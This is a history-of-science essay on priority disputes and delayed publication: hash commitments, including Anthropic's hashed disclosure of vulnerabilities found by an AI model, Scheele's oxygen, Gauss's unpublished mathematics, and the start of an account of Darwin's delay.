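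Such a hash is called hiding because nobody knows a practical way to work back from it to the file, and binding because nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share it. A modern Hooke could type "ut tensio, sic vis", add a long random number, and publish the hash of the combined text. Two years later he would publish the sentence and the number, and anyone could hash them and check that the result matched. Without the random number, a rival who suspected the law could hash a few likely wordings and look for a match.

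Mathematicians already use hashes and encryption to record results without revealing them. The Ramanujan Machine, a project that uses computers to look for formulas, ran a challenge in 2026 and listed the SHA-256 hash of each submission with the time to the second. The organizers promised credit in order of submission. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten research questions to test AI systems and kept their own answers encrypted for a short time so that no system could copy them.

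The AI company Anthropic has published hashes of findings it was keeping secret. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in April that one of the company's models had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. They could not describe most of them, because over 99% of the flaws had not yet been repaired and attackers could have used the details. For the undisclosed flaws that they did discuss, they published hashes and promised to release the documents behind them within 135 days of reporting each flaw to the people responsible for the software. For one flaw, in a program that runs virtual machines (simulated computers inside a real one), they published a 56-character hash beginning b63304b2 but did not name the program.

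Carlini and colleagues admit in a footnote that a hash proves nothing about what is in a file, which could be empty. Until they release the documents, readers have to take the findings on trust, as Hooke's readers did in 1676.

Anthropic later extended the practice to a public ledger, which held 7,349 hashes on 2 November 2026. With a list that long, as with anagrams and envelopes, an author can commit to many guesses, reveal the correct ones and keep quiet about the rest. Anthropic's partial remedy, described in *About this dashboard* (2026), is never to remove a hash. If the company drops a finding, for example because it duplicates a known flaw, the hash stays on the list marked as withdrawn, so readers can count the withdrawn findings.

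The "date committed" beside each hash is weaker evidence because it comes from the company's own records, and Anthropic (2026) warns that it can be earlier than the day anyone computed or listed the hash. For an outsider, firm evidence begins on the day the hash first appeared in public.

### Credit without a longer lead

These devices help to settle who was first once a rival has appeared, but they do nothing to delay him, and an anagram that names its subject, as Hooke's did, may even give him a hint. Doeblin's envelope in Paris could not slow Itô down in Japan. In February 1901 Charles Bertolus of Saint-Étienne deposited a note proposing that electric lamps should use filaments of a heat-resistant metal such as tungsten instead of carbon. He did not say how to make fine wire from tungsten, which is brittle. The Hungarian company Tungsram took out its first patent on a tungsten lamp in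 1903, and the Academy did not open Bertolus's note until 2010.

The same limit applies to Anthropic's hashes. A hash with a reliable date could show that Anthropic had known of a flaw first, but it could not stop someone else from finding the flaw and using it in an attack. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, describes a flaw in OpenSSL. OpenSSL is a program library that encrypts much of the traffic on the internet. The security company AISLE found the flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. Garrity also noticed several entries where a fix seemed to be older than Anthropic's report, perhaps because the programmers had found the flaw themselves. He expects other researchers with AI tools to find many of the same flaws while Anthropic works through its backlog.

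## Scheele's oxygen and the delayed book

Carl Wilhelm Scheele, a pharmacist's assistant in Sweden, made oxygen in about 1771 or 1772, at least two years before the English minister and chemist Joseph Priestley. Unlike Newton, who chose to keep the calculus out of print, Scheele wanted to publish his discovery, and he told other chemists about it before he did. But his book came out only in August 1777. By then Priestley had published an account of the gas, and Lavoisier was using it to rebuild the theory of burning.

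### Fire air

Chemists of the time believed that every combustible material contained phlogiston, a substance it gave off as it burned. Scheele believed this too, but he came to doubt that air was a single element. In one experiment he sealed a solution of liver of sulphur, a compound of sulphur and potash, in a bottle with twenty ounces of air, measured by the weight of water that would fill the same space. When he opened the bottle under water two weeks later, six ounces of water rushed in to replace the lost air. Leaving the bottle for four months made no difference. Scheele concluded that air consists of two fluids, and that only one of them, between a quarter and a third of the whole, attracts phlogiston. Oxygen is now known to make up about a fifth of air.

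He then had to find out where the missing air had gone. It was not in the air left behind, which was slightly lighter than ordinary air, and he could not recover it from the liquid. He guessed that it had joined with phlogiston to form heat, which escaped through the glass. The guess was wrong, but it usefully suggested that a substance that attracted phlogiston strongly enough might pull it out of heat and set the air free. *Discovering Oxygen* (Salvi, 2021) follows the reasoning that led Scheele from this idea to nitric acid.

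Scheele describes the experiment in *Discovery of Oxygen, Part 2*, a partial English translation of his book. He heated fuming nitric acid in a small glass retort. The vapour came over red, then colourless, then red again. He then removed the receiving vessel and took an ox bladder, empty except for some milk of lime to protect it from the acid, and tied it to the neck of the retort. The bladder slowly filled with a gas he called fire air. After everything cooled, he moved some of the gas into a bottle and lowered in a small lighted candle, which burned with a large flame bright enough "to dazzle the eyes". When he mixed one part of the gas with three parts of air in which nothing would burn, the mixture behaved just like ordinary air.

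In modern terms, strong heat breaks nitric acid down:

4HNO₃ → 4NO₂ + 2H₂O + O₂

The nitrogen dioxide (NO₂) is the red vapour, and the oxygen filled the bladder.

Scheele saw that a critic could call the gas a vapour of the acid. He answered that such a vapour should be corrosive and form saltpetre with alkalis, but the gas did neither. He also got the same gas from quite different materials. He mixed powdered black manganese (manganese dioxide) with concentrated sulphuric acid and heated it until the retort glowed red. The cheapest source was saltpetre, one ounce of which gave enough gas to fill the space of fifty ounces of water.

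The manganese experiment dates the discovery. According to Salvi, Scheele's laboratory notes of 1771–72 describe it, and Scheele could already distinguish the gas, which he then called air of vitriol, from common air. But the notes are difficult to use as evidence. Uno Boklund, a chemist who edited the manuscripts, describes them in his encyclopedia biography *Scheele, Carl Wilhelm* as ungrammatical German in a terrible hand, full of abbreviations and obsolete symbols. The polar explorer Adolf Erik Nordenskiöld published extracts in 1892 for patriotic reasons, to prove that Scheele had come first, and stopped deciphering the notes once he had done so. The physicist C. W. Oseen published a fuller edition in 1942, but experts rejected his dating, and Salvi relies partly on that edition.

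Boklund severely criticized both editors, but he too dated Scheele's discovery at least two years before Priestley's. Scheele therefore seems to have discovered oxygen first, though the exact year is uncertain. The notes had stayed among his own papers, which would normally weaken them as proof, but he had no obvious reason to fake them. According to Salvi, he did not even claim priority in his book.

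Nordenskiöld's extracts changed whom textbooks credited with discovering oxygen. *Immortal fame of the Swedish apothecary and chemist* (2018), a review of the literature on Scheele, finds that earlier writers had mostly credited Priestley. The German chemist Albert Ladenburg credited Priestley in the 1900 edition of his history of chemistry and Scheele in the 1907 edition.

### Priestley's gas and Lavoisier's explanation

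Priestley was testing a long list of solids to see what "air" each would give off. Orange, in *Oxygen and One God*, places him at Bowood, Lord Shelburne's country house in Wiltshire, on 1 August 1774. Priestley, in *Joseph Priestley (1733-1804)*, recalls that he had acquired a lens twelve inches across, with which he could focus sunlight on a sample held over mercury in an upturned vessel. That day he tried it on the red oxide of mercury, which gave off a gas.

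Priestley did not know what the gas was. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn (1962), in *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, describes how Priestley first took it for nitrous oxide, which he already knew. In 1775 he decided that it was common air with less phlogiston than usual. On this view, a candle burned so well in it because the gas had plenty of room for the phlogiston that the flame gave off. In *The discovery of oxygen, part 1*, the editor says that Priestley's 1775 book contained the first published account of the discovery.

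A standard test had helped to mislead Priestley. To measure the "goodness" of an air, chemists mixed two volumes of it with one volume of nitric oxide, shook the mixture over water and measured what remained. Oxygen reacts with nitric oxide to form a gas that dissolves in water, so a better air should leave less behind. But one volume of nitric oxide can use up only part of two volumes of pure oxygen, and the leftover oxygen made the gas look like ordinary air. Lavoisier made the same mistake with the same test. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide and found that almost nothing was left.

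Priestley visited Paris in October 1774 and told Lavoisier and other scientists about his gas. Lavoisier already believed that burning bodies absorb part of the air, as he had written in his sealed note of 1772. Early in 1775 he reported that heated red oxide of mercury gives off unusually pure ordinary air. By 1777 he had concluded that the gas was a distinct substance and one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere, a conclusion Priestley never accepted. Lavoisier built a new theory of combustion on the gas, without phlogiston.

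### The letter to Lavoisier

Lavoisier had also heard from Scheele that October. Earlier in the year he had sent the Swedish Academy of Sciences a copy of his new book and promised another for Scheele. Scheele wrote to thank him on 30 September 1774. He had no large burning glass, so he asked Lavoisier to use his own on a compound of silver. Lavoisier was to dissolve silver in nitric acid, precipitate it with an alkali, and heat the dried powder under a bell jar, with quicklime in the water below to absorb the fixed air (carbon dioxide). Scheele hoped Lavoisier would then see how much air appeared, and whether a candle could burn and animals could live in it.

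Anyone who followed the instructions in Scheele's letter to Lavoisier would have made oxygen. In the passage on the experiment, Scheele told Lavoisier what to heat and what to test for, but he asked how the gas would affect a candle and animals instead of stating the effects, and he did not say that he had found a new gas. A reader as able as Lavoisier could still have guessed that Scheele expected a striking result. Boklund is too generous in describing the letter as a free disclosure of the discovery, with complete information on the gas's chemical nature and its effects on living things.

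Severinghaus (2003), in *Fire-air and dephlogistication*, reports a version of the story taught in Scandinavia, in which Lavoisier denied ever receiving Scheele's letter. But Lavoisier's biographer Édouard Grimaux found it among Lavoisier's papers and published it in 1890. A later biographer, Jean-Pierre Poirier, states that the letter arrived on 15 October 1774 and that Lavoisier never answered it. Poirier found this hard to excuse because Lavoisier was usually punctual with his letters. In a play by the chemists Carl Djerassi and Roald Hoffmann, Madame Lavoisier hides the letter from her husband, a story that *Immortal fame of the Swedish apothecary and chemist* treats as fiction.

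Whether Lavoisier used Scheele's letter is harder to establish, because Priestley told him about the new gas in the same month. In the experiments he reported in 1775, Lavoisier used Priestley's material, the red oxide of mercury, rather than Scheele's silver compound. This suggests Priestley was the more important source, though Scheele's letter may have made Lavoisier take the subject more seriously.

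### How the book was delayed

Scheele could have published sooner. He had been writing for the Swedish Academy's journal since 1771, and its 1774 volume included his paper on manganese. That paper would have been a natural place to mention the gas he got from manganese and sulphuric acid, but he left it out. He seems to have been saving it for a complete treatise on air and fire, which he worked on when he wasn't working as a pharmacist.

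On 2 August 1774 Scheele wrote to Per Wargentin, the Academy's secretary, that until recently he had thought himself alone in knowing certain phenomena, but that "some Englishman had gone very far in his researches". He can't have meant Priestley's burning-lens experiment, which had taken place only the day before. Boklund thinks the news of a rival may have pushed Scheele to write up his results. If so, competition partly forced him to disclose them in the book, although he had begun collecting material for it earlier.

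Scheele wrote the manuscript in the autumn of 1775, just after moving to the small town of Köping to run a pharmacy, and had it ready for the printer on 22 December. It went to Magnus Swederus, an Uppsala bookseller. The title page of Scheele's *Chemische Abhandlung von der Luft und dem Feuer* names Swederus as the publisher, though historians sometimes call him the printer. Torbern Bergman, the professor of chemistry at Uppsala and Scheele's patron, had promised a preface. He repeated many of the experiments so that he could vouch for them, and did not deliver the preface until 1 July 1777. The book came out the next month.

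The manuscript took about twenty months to reach readers. Salvi cites an estimate that the book could have appeared a year earlier without Bergman. Printing and misunderstandings with Swederus took up the other eight months or so. Scheele was anxious and blamed others for the wait, but such delays were common in the eighteenth century. Bergman's diligence also helped Scheele somewhat, since it meant a professor had checked the work.

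However, neither man caused Scheele to lose first publication of the gas. Priestley's account appeared in 1775, and even without Bergman's delay, Scheele's book would not have come out until about the summer of 1776. Scheele had already lost his lead of two or three years by the time he sent off the manuscript. He might have kept that lead by describing the gas in a few lines of his manganese paper.

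Bergman may have published Scheele's discovery for him. He included a summary in a memoir on chemical attraction for an Uppsala journal, and Boklund believed the memoir came out many months before Priestley announced anything. Salvi is less sure, because one passage seems to refer to events in the spring of 1776. If that passage was added late, while the memoir was still waiting to be printed, the summary came out after Priestley's book.

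### Kuhn on the date of the discovery

Oxygen is Kuhn's main example of why it can be a mistake to ask who made a discovery and when. Priestley collected the gas in 1774, but his sample was impure. If collecting impure oxygen counts as discovering it, then everyone who ever bottled air discovered it. Priestley misidentified the gas twice. Lavoisier misidentified it in 1775, and even in 1777 he thought oxygen contained a "principle of acidity" and became a gas by combining with caloric, an imaginary fluid of heat. Chemists kept the principle of acidity until after 1810 and caloric until the 1860s, but nobody would date the discovery of oxygen that late.

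Kuhn concluded that discovering a new kind of thing involves "recognizing both that something is and what it is". When scientists don't yet have the right concepts, this takes time and often more than one person. He accepted that oxygen was discovered between 1774 and about 1777, but thought any more exact date arbitrary.

The second half of Kuhn's requirement has a weakness. Schindler, in *Scientific Discovery*, a partial defence of Kuhn, asks how correct the discoverer's idea of the thing has to be. J. J. Thomson gets credit for discovering the electron in 1897, although he did not know that electrons also behave like waves. The requirement must allow some false beliefs, or nobody would count as a discoverer. But dropping it would give too many people credit. *Eight sages over five centuries share oxygen's discovery* (2016) includes Michael Sendivogius, who died in 1636 and knew of a "food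 of life" in the air that he identified with the gas from heated saltpetre.

Kuhn reached his dates by leaving Scheele out. His reason was that Scheele published only after others had repeatedly announced the discovery, and so had no effect on what happened. That is fair in a book about how new facts change a science, but it can't tell us who knew what first. With Scheele included, the three men compare as follows:

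| | Made the gas | Published on it | Described it as a distinct part of the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheele | 1771–72 | 1777 | By December 1775, in manuscript |
| Priestley | August 1774 | 1775 | Never |
| Lavoisier | By early 1775 | 1775 | By 1777 |

The last column assumes that Scheele's text did not change much while it was in press. Scheele was wrong about heat, but he understood before Lavoisier did that air is a mixture and that fire air is the part that supports burning. He was therefore privately ahead of Lavoisier too, and here the twenty months did matter. If the book had come out in 1776, Scheele might have been the first to publish that conclusion.

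## Gauss's unpublished mathematics and the people who found it again

The German mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss (1777–1855) chose to leave much of his best work unpublished, unlike Scheele, who wanted to publish his discovery but was delayed by other people. When others later discovered some of Gauss's work independently, he told them or his friends that he had known it for years.

Historians can check some of these claims against his diary. By 1796 he was filling it with short, dated notes in Latin on what he had just found. An entry shows what he had written down by that day, if they can work out what it means. His dated letters are also good evidence, but his later recollections are weaker. Cox (1984) warns in *The Arithmetic-Geometric Mean of Gauss*, which draws on the diary and notebooks, that Gauss sometimes misremembered dates.

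### Least squares

Suppose a surveyor measures the same length three times and gets 10.1, 10.2 and 10.6 metres. The method of least squares tells him to choose the length x that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible:

S = (10.1 − x)² + (10.2 − x)² + (10.6 − x)²

If x is 10.2, S is 0.01 + 0 + 0.16 = 0.17. If x is 10.3, S is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.14, the smallest possible value. Calculus shows that the slope of S is zero when the three errors add up to zero, which happens when x is 30.9 ÷ 3 = 10.3.

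For a single quantity, least squares only gives the ordinary average, but it is valuable because it also works for several unknowns at once. An astronomer with twenty sightings of a comet and six numbers to find for its orbit can't fit every sighting exactly, and the method gives him a definite compromise.

The French mathematician Adrien-Marie Legendre published the method of least squares in 1805, with a clear explanation and a worked example, in a book on the orbits of comets. In 1809 Gauss described it in *Theoria motus*, his book on the motion of planets and comets. He mentioned Legendre but said that he had been using the method since 1795, when he was about eighteen. Legendre wrote to him that May, and Gauss did not answer. In 1820 Legendre published a reply that the Encyclopedia of Mathematics calls "venomous".

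Gauss had printed nothing on least squares before 1805, so his claim depends on indirect evidence. The historian of statistics Stigler (1981) examined that evidence in *Gauss and the Invention of Least Squares*. Gauss's word counts for something, since he had no need to make false claims. But the mathematics was trivial for him, and Stigler thought he might have come across the method early, passed over it as one of many, and seen its importance only when he read Legendre. Gauss's diary doesn't settle the matter. On 17 June 1798 he noted that he had defended the calculus of probability against Laplace, the leading French authority, but this shows only that he was thinking about probability that month.

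Gauss also said that he had told other astronomers about least squares before 1805, including Wilhelm Olbers and Franz von Zach. Von Zach edited an astronomical journal, and Stigler found three passages on the method published there in 1806 and 1807. All three credited Legendre without mentioning Gauss.

Olbers did support Gauss in print in 1816, though Stigler described him as a reluctant witness who gave way after seven years of prodding. Sheynin (2014) attacks Stigler angrily in *Addenda to the Paper C.F. Gauss and the Method of Least Squares*, and makes a good case from the letters that this description is unfair. Gauss first asked Olbers in October 1809 whether he remembered hearing about the method, and apparently got no direct answer. In January 1812 he asked for a public statement. Olbers agreed "with pleasure" within seven weeks, but published nothing suitable for including the statement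 until 1816. The astronomer Friedrich Bessel also testified, in 1832, that Gauss had told him about the method before 1805.

These are all memories, and the dates don't quite agree. According to the short history of the method in *State space description of national economies*, Gauss had asked Olbers about conversations in 1803 and 1804, but Olbers's footnote gave 1802.

One document does have an early date. In 1799 Gauss published a letter about a French survey of the line from Dunkirk to Barcelona, whose results fixed the length of the first metre. He had applied "my method" to the four measured stretches in order to find the shape of the Earth, and had spotted a misprint while doing so. The Earth is slightly flattened at the poles, so a degree of latitude gets longer towards them. At latitude L its length is roughly

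z + y sin²L

That leaves two unknowns, z and y, and four measurements, which is a natural problem for least squares.

Stigler did the calculation and found a flattening of 1 part in 158, whereas Gauss had found 1 in 187. With a more elaborate formula, Stigler matched Gauss's figure for the distance from the pole to the equator, but not the flattening as well. He still thought that Gauss had probably used some form of least squares. This seems generous, because Stigler had tried many formulas and starting values to match one of the two numbers. Celmiņš reworked the data in *The method of Gauss in 1799* (1998) and concluded that neither least squares nor any other approach Gauss mentioned could give his result. Sheynin objects that a mismatch can't refute Gauss, who often made slips in his calculations and may have trusted some measurements more than others. That is a reasonable defence, but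 it also means that the 1799 figures can't confirm the claim.

Gauss probably knew the principle of least squares before Legendre published it, since two respected astronomers remembered hearing it from him. But even Sheynin accepts that there is no direct proof that Gauss used it before 1805. The date of 1795 depends on Gauss's word, and in some later accounts he gave 1794 instead.

Gauss's most famous calculation was the orbit of Ceres, now classed as a dwarf planet. The Italian astronomer Giuseppe Piazzi discovered Ceres on 1 January 1801 and followed it for about six weeks before he lost it. Gauss worked out the orbit from Piazzi's few sightings, and astronomers found Ceres later that year near the place he had predicted, as *A Brief History of Inference in Astronomy* (2025) recounts. Gauss announced the result without explaining how he had calculated it.

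Historians disagree about whether Gauss used least squares to calculate the orbit. *How Ordinary Elimination Became Gaussian Elimination* (2009) states that he did. But three good sightings normally determine an orbit exactly, leaving nothing to average, so a successful prediction doesn't show which method he used. In May 1802 Gauss wrote to Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal, that his method gave the orbit as exactly as the observations would permit. *Theory of Probability and Statistics as Exemplified in Short Dictums* (2021) quotes the letter and notes that it does not prove he had used least squares. *Theory of Probability. A Historical Essay* (2018) suggests that he may at least have used least squares for trial calculations, which is plausible but unproven.

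### The arithmetic-geometric mean and elliptic functions

The evidence is much better for elliptic functions, where Gauss's diary and notebooks record the work almost month by month. It grew out of a simple procedure. Take two numbers and replace them with their ordinary average and their geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. Then do the same to the new pair, and keep going. The two numbers quickly close in on a single value, their arithmetic-geometric mean. For √2 and 1 the steps are:

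| Step | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.41421356 | 1.00000000 |
| 1 | 1.20710678 | 1.18920712 |
| 2 | 1.19815695 | 1.19812352 |
| 3 | 1.19814023 | 1.19814023 |

Gauss, working by hand, got nineteen correct decimal places.

He had met the same number somewhere else. In January 1797 he had begun to study the lemniscate, a curve shaped like a figure eight. Its length involves an integral very like the one for a circle. With π for the circle and ϖ for half the length of the lemniscate,

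π = 2∫₀¹ dz/√(1 − z²) = 3.14159…

ϖ = 2∫₀¹ dz/√(1 − z⁴) = 2.62206…

The second integral differs only in having z⁴ in place of z², but it is far harder to handle. It is an elliptic integral, a type that arises in calculating the lengths of ellipses and in many problems of mechanics. By July 1798 Gauss had calculated π/ϖ to many places. On 30 May 1799 he noted in his diary that the arithmetic-geometric mean of 1 and √2 agreed with π/ϖ to eleven decimal places, and added that a proof "will surely open an entirely new field of analysis".

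He had no proof yet, but an agreement that close was very unlikely to be chance. It connected a procedure for averaging numbers, which he later said he had known since he was fourteen, with a curve that seemed to have nothing to do with averages. It also suggested that the same few steps might evaluate a whole family of difficult integrals. By December he had shown that they do. If M is the arithmetic-geometric mean of a and b, then

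∫₀^(π/2) dφ/√(a² cos²φ + b² sin²φ) = π/(2M)

Gauss's neatest proof, which he published only in 1818, shows that replacing a and b with their average and geometric mean doesn't change the integral. As this step is repeated, both numbers approach M. In the limit, the square root becomes M because cos²φ + sin²φ = 1, so the integral equals that of 1/M from 0 to π/2, which is π/(2M).

Gauss also studied elliptic functions, which undo these integrals as the sine function undoes the integral for the circle. On 3 June 1800 he recorded in his diary that he had a general theory of these functions. The dated evidence for his work on elliptic functions is strong, but scholars still argue about how much of the related theory of modular functions he had by 1800, because some essential formulas first appear in his notes in 1805.

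Gauss had read James Stirling's 1730 work on this integral, in which Stirling calculated half of 1.19814… to many places. In 1785 Joseph-Louis Lagrange published the averaging procedure and the key step of the proof, but he never saw how much they could lead to. Gauss maintained that he had found them independently.

For years Gauss intended to publish. He started two manuscripts in 1800 and mentioned the project in print in 1801, but the only article he published on the arithmetic-geometric mean, in 1818, dealt mainly with astronomy. Cox thinks the full work was too big to finish. Then in 1827 the Norwegian Niels Henrik Abel and the German Carl Jacobi, both in their twenties, began to publish on elliptic functions.

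Gauss gave up his plans to publish. In 1828 he wrote that Abel's work on elliptic functions had anticipated his and relieved him of the burden for "one third of these matters", and he praised Abel's concise and elegant treatment. He dated his own investigations from 1798, which fits his diary. The other two thirds were the arithmetic-geometric mean and modular functions. Mathematicians saw the full extent of his results on the arithmetic-geometric mean only when his collected works came out between 1868 and 1927.

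Legendre suffered from Gauss's silence. He had spent decades on elliptic integrals and published his treatise on them in 1825 and 1826. In 1828 he had to add a third volume to describe the papers by Abel and Jacobi that had made much of the treatise obsolete. Gauss had known the central ideas for more than 25 years.

### Non-Euclidean geometry

Euclid built his geometry on a handful of assumptions, and one of them, the parallel postulate, always seemed less obvious than the rest. In its usual modern form, it states that through a point outside a given line there is exactly one line that never meets the first. Mathematicians tried for two thousand years to prove it from the other assumptions. A common approach was to suppose it false and look for a contradiction. Before 1800, Girolamo Saccheri had derived many strange consequences this way, but he judged them absurd.

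If more than one parallel can pass through the point, the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180°, and the shortfall is in exact proportion to the triangle's area. In modern notation, a triangle whose angles are α, β and γ in radians has the area

k²(π − α − β − γ)

Here k is a fixed length that the geometry does not determine. No angle can be less than zero, so no triangle can have an area greater than πk², however long its sides. If k is vast compared with the solar system, nobody could detect the difference from Euclidean geometry by measuring.

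Nikolai Lobachevsky, a professor at Kazan in Russia, began to publish on non-Euclidean geometry in 1829. János Bolyai, a young Hungarian officer in the Austrian army, had found it independently by 1823. That autumn he wrote to his father, Farkas, that "from nothing I have created a new different world", as *Words That Bent Space* records. According to American Scientist (2005), he worried that rivals might overtake him and published hastily in 1832, in an appendix to one of his father's books. He did not know that Lobachevsky had already published.

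Farkas, a close friend of Gauss from university, sent him the appendix. Burris (2003), in *Gauss And Non-Euclidean Geometry*, translates Gauss's reply of 6 March 1832. Gauss wrote that he could not praise the work, because "to praise it would be to praise myself". He said that almost all of it agreed with his own thoughts, some of which went back thirty to thirty-five years, and that he was delighted that his old friend's son had got ahead of him. He also sketched some proofs of his own and suggested that János try to find the volume of a tetrahedron.

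*Gauss and non-Euclidean geometry* (Urquhart, 2007), a post to a mailing list, quotes Gauss's biographer W. K. Bühler as saying that János was "particularly hurt". Bühler complained that from 1815 Gauss told anyone who sent him work on the subject that he had long known it. Yet three weeks before he wrote to Farkas, Gauss had told his former student Christian Gerling that János was "a genius of the first class" and admitted that his own ideas in 1798 were much less developed than János's. Gauss left that admission out of the letter to Farkas, where he made his claim of thirty to thirty-five years.

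The surviving letters show how Gauss's views changed. In December 1799 he told Farkas that his own work made the truth of geometry "dubious". But in 1804, after finding a gap in Farkas's attempted proof of the parallel postulate, he wrote that he still hoped someone would get past the obstacle. By 1816 he could see nothing contradictory in a geometry without the postulate, and in 1817 he wrote that he was increasingly convinced nobody could prove it. In March 1819 he told Gerling that he could solve every problem in the new geometry once he knew its constant, and gave the correct upper limit for the area of a triangle. In 1824 he called the new geometry consistent in a letter to Franz Taurinus, a lawyer who had sent him another attempted proof. Urquhart considers that letter strong evidence that Gauss had the basic ideas before Lobachevsky published.

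In 1846, after looking again at a book by Lobachevsky, Gauss claimed in a letter that he had held the same beliefs for fifty-four years, since 1792. Kutateladze (2007) translates the letter in *Gauss and non-Euclidean geometry*. Gauss also wrote that Lobachevsky's route was quite different from his own, but that the content held nothing new for him. He was fifteen in 1792 and may well have begun to have doubts then, but the letter of 1804 shows that he had still not reached the conclusion.

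Soon after Gauss arrived at non-Euclidean geometry, he learned that someone else had too. In December 1818 Ferdinand Schweikart, a law professor and the uncle of Taurinus, sent him a short note setting out the main features of what Schweikart called astral geometry. Gauss was overjoyed and agreed with nearly all of it. Schweikart had worked out far less than Gauss, but he had found the central idea for himself and was keeping it private.

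None of them had proved that the new geometry was free of contradictions, though they had worked with it long enough to feel sure that it was. Gauss came close to a proof without noticing, because he had studied curved surfaces on which triangles behave as they do in the new geometry. ThatsMaths' *Gauss Misses a Trick* (2013) describes how he missed the connection, which would have given him a concrete model of the geometry and shown it to be as consistent as Euclid's.

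### Why he did not publish

Gauss's high standards are the usual explanation for why he left so much unpublished. His motto was *Pauca sed matura*, "few, but ripe", and he published only work he considered complete. His friend and biographer Sartorius von Waltershausen recalled him saying that nobody should see the scaffolding once a good building was finished. This is a later recollection, but Gauss's work on elliptic functions supports it, since he repeatedly started to write up the theory and kept finding more to add.

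The same standards explain his silence about least squares less well, because the method takes a page to describe. He may not have thought it important. During the dispute he said the idea was so simple that many people must have used it before him. If he believed that in the 1790s, he would have seen little reason to publish. But he said it only after Legendre had published, and it fits badly with the trouble he took to find witnesses.

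Gauss's letters from the time are evidence that he feared an argument over non-Euclidean geometry. In 1818 he warned Gerling that anyone who questioned Euclid would have wasps flying around his head. In 1824 he told Taurinus to keep his letter private. In January 1829 he wrote to Bessel that he might not publish his work on the subject in his lifetime because he feared "the cry of the Boeotians", a people the ancient Athenians mocked as stupid. Bessel urged him to publish anyway.

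Gauss also complained to Taurinus that he had too little leisure, and to Farkas that hardly anyone was interested in the problem or understood it. These reasons may all be true, and his fear of a dispute may have made it easier to stay busy with other things. But he mentioned that fear in letters to several people over more than ten years, before he had any rival's book to explain away, so it deserves the most weight.

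### The length of the gaps and the cost of silence

The discovery gaps look quite different if they start from the dates Gauss gave instead of the dates that other evidence supports:

| Result | Date Gauss later gave | Earliest good support | Rival's result | Gap by Gauss's date | Gap by the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1795 | Friends' memories of 1802–04 | Legendre, 1805 | 10 years | 1–3 years |
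| Elliptic functions | 1798 | Diary and notebooks, 1797–1800 | Abel and Jacobi, 1827 | 29 years | 27–30 years |
| Non-Euclidean geometry | 1792 | Letters, 1816–19 | János Bolyai, 1823 | 31 years | 4–7 years |

Elliptic functions are the only case where the gap between Gauss's discovery and its rediscovery is both long and well documented. Even there, Abel and Jacobi had some help, because Gauss had hinted at the theory in his 1801 book and Jacobi knew Gauss's 1818 article well.

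Leibniz's success eventually drove Newton into print, but Gauss treated Abel's papers and János's appendix as a reason to stop writing up his own unpublished theories. He told Farkas that he had meant to set down his geometry so that it would not perish with him, and that he was now spared the effort. Least squares is a partial exception, since he did claim it in 1809, though in a book on orbits that needed the method anyway.

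*Theory of Probability. A Historical Essay* quotes the judgement that Gauss cared a great deal about priority, and that he enjoyed the advantage of secrecy without losing his priority in the eyes of later generations. This is fair for elliptic functions but too generous for least squares, where his claim is still open to dispute and Stigler argues that Legendre made other people understand and use the method. Gauss could also risk staying silent because he was already famous. Scholars spent decades editing his papers, which few discoverers can expect.

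Gauss's silence hurt János Bolyai and Lobachevsky more than it hurt him. Mathematicians largely ignored both men at first. Lewis (2025) judges that they never received credit in proportion to their achievements, even after the American mathematician George Bruce Halsted took up their cause in the 1890s. Gauss praised both warmly in private letters. He was the one mathematician whose public support would have been hard to ignore, and he could have given it without publishing any of his own geometry.

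## Why Darwin had not published by 1858

Charles Darwin, the English naturalist, worked out natural selection in 1838 and had still not published it nearly twenty years later. Many historians say he feared an outcry, the reason Gauss gave friends for holding back his non-Euclidean geometry. But they have found no clear statement of this from Darwin himself and have had to infer his fear from scattered remarks.

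Darwin held two ideas that are easy to run together. One was that species change over time and descend from common ancestors, which naturalists then called transmutation. Others had already published versions of it, including the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. The second idea, natural selection, was Darwin's explanation of how species change:

Individuals of a species differ, and their offspring tend to inherit the differences. More are born than can survive, so those whose differences help them in their surroundings leave more offspring on average. Over many generations the helpful differences build up, until the population has changed enough to be a new species.

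### From the first notebook to the unfinished book

Darwin came home in 1836 from a five-year voyage on HMS *Beagle*. On 28 September 1838 he read an essay by the economist Thomas Malthus, who argued that human populations tend to outgrow their food supply. Darwin later recalled that he then "had at last got a theory by which to work".

| Date | Darwin's work on species |
|---|---|
| 1837 | Comes to believe in transmutation and opens his first notebook on it |
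| September 1838 | Reads Malthus and arrives at natural selection |
| June 1842 | Writes a 35-page sketch in pencil |
| July 1844 | Finishes a 230-page essay |
| October 1846 to September 1854 | Works mainly on barnacles |
| September 1854 | Begins sorting his notes on species |
| May 1856 | Begins a large book on species, on the advice of the geologist Charles Lyell |
| June 1858 | Has written more than ten chapters when a letter arrives from the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace, who has found the same theory |

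Darwin wanted his 1844 essay published if he died. In *To Emma Darwin 5 July 1844* he asked his wife to spend £400, or £500 if necessary, on an editor who would improve, enlarge and publish it. His first choice was Lyell. If nobody would do the job thoroughly, she was to publish the essay as it stood, with a note that he had written it from memory and "with no intention of publication in its present form".

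Some scholars have read these instructions as a sign that Darwin did not want to publish the theory himself. The Darwin Correspondence Project's *Darwin in letters, 1844-1846* finds it more plausible that he feared dying before he could finish. He had been too ill even to write letters for much of 1841 and 1842.

### The case for fear

In 1974 the psychologist Howard Gruber explained the delay mainly by fear, arguing that Darwin dreaded persecution and ridicule, above all for materialism, the view that the mind is a product of the brain. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould agreed in 1977 that fear must have mattered at least as much as the need for more evidence. In their 1991 biography, Adrian Desmond and James Moore added a political motive. Radicals of the 1830s and 1840s could use evolution against the established order, and Darwin was a wealthy gentleman. Desmond and Moore held that he buried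 his theory for twenty years, "petrified for his respectability".

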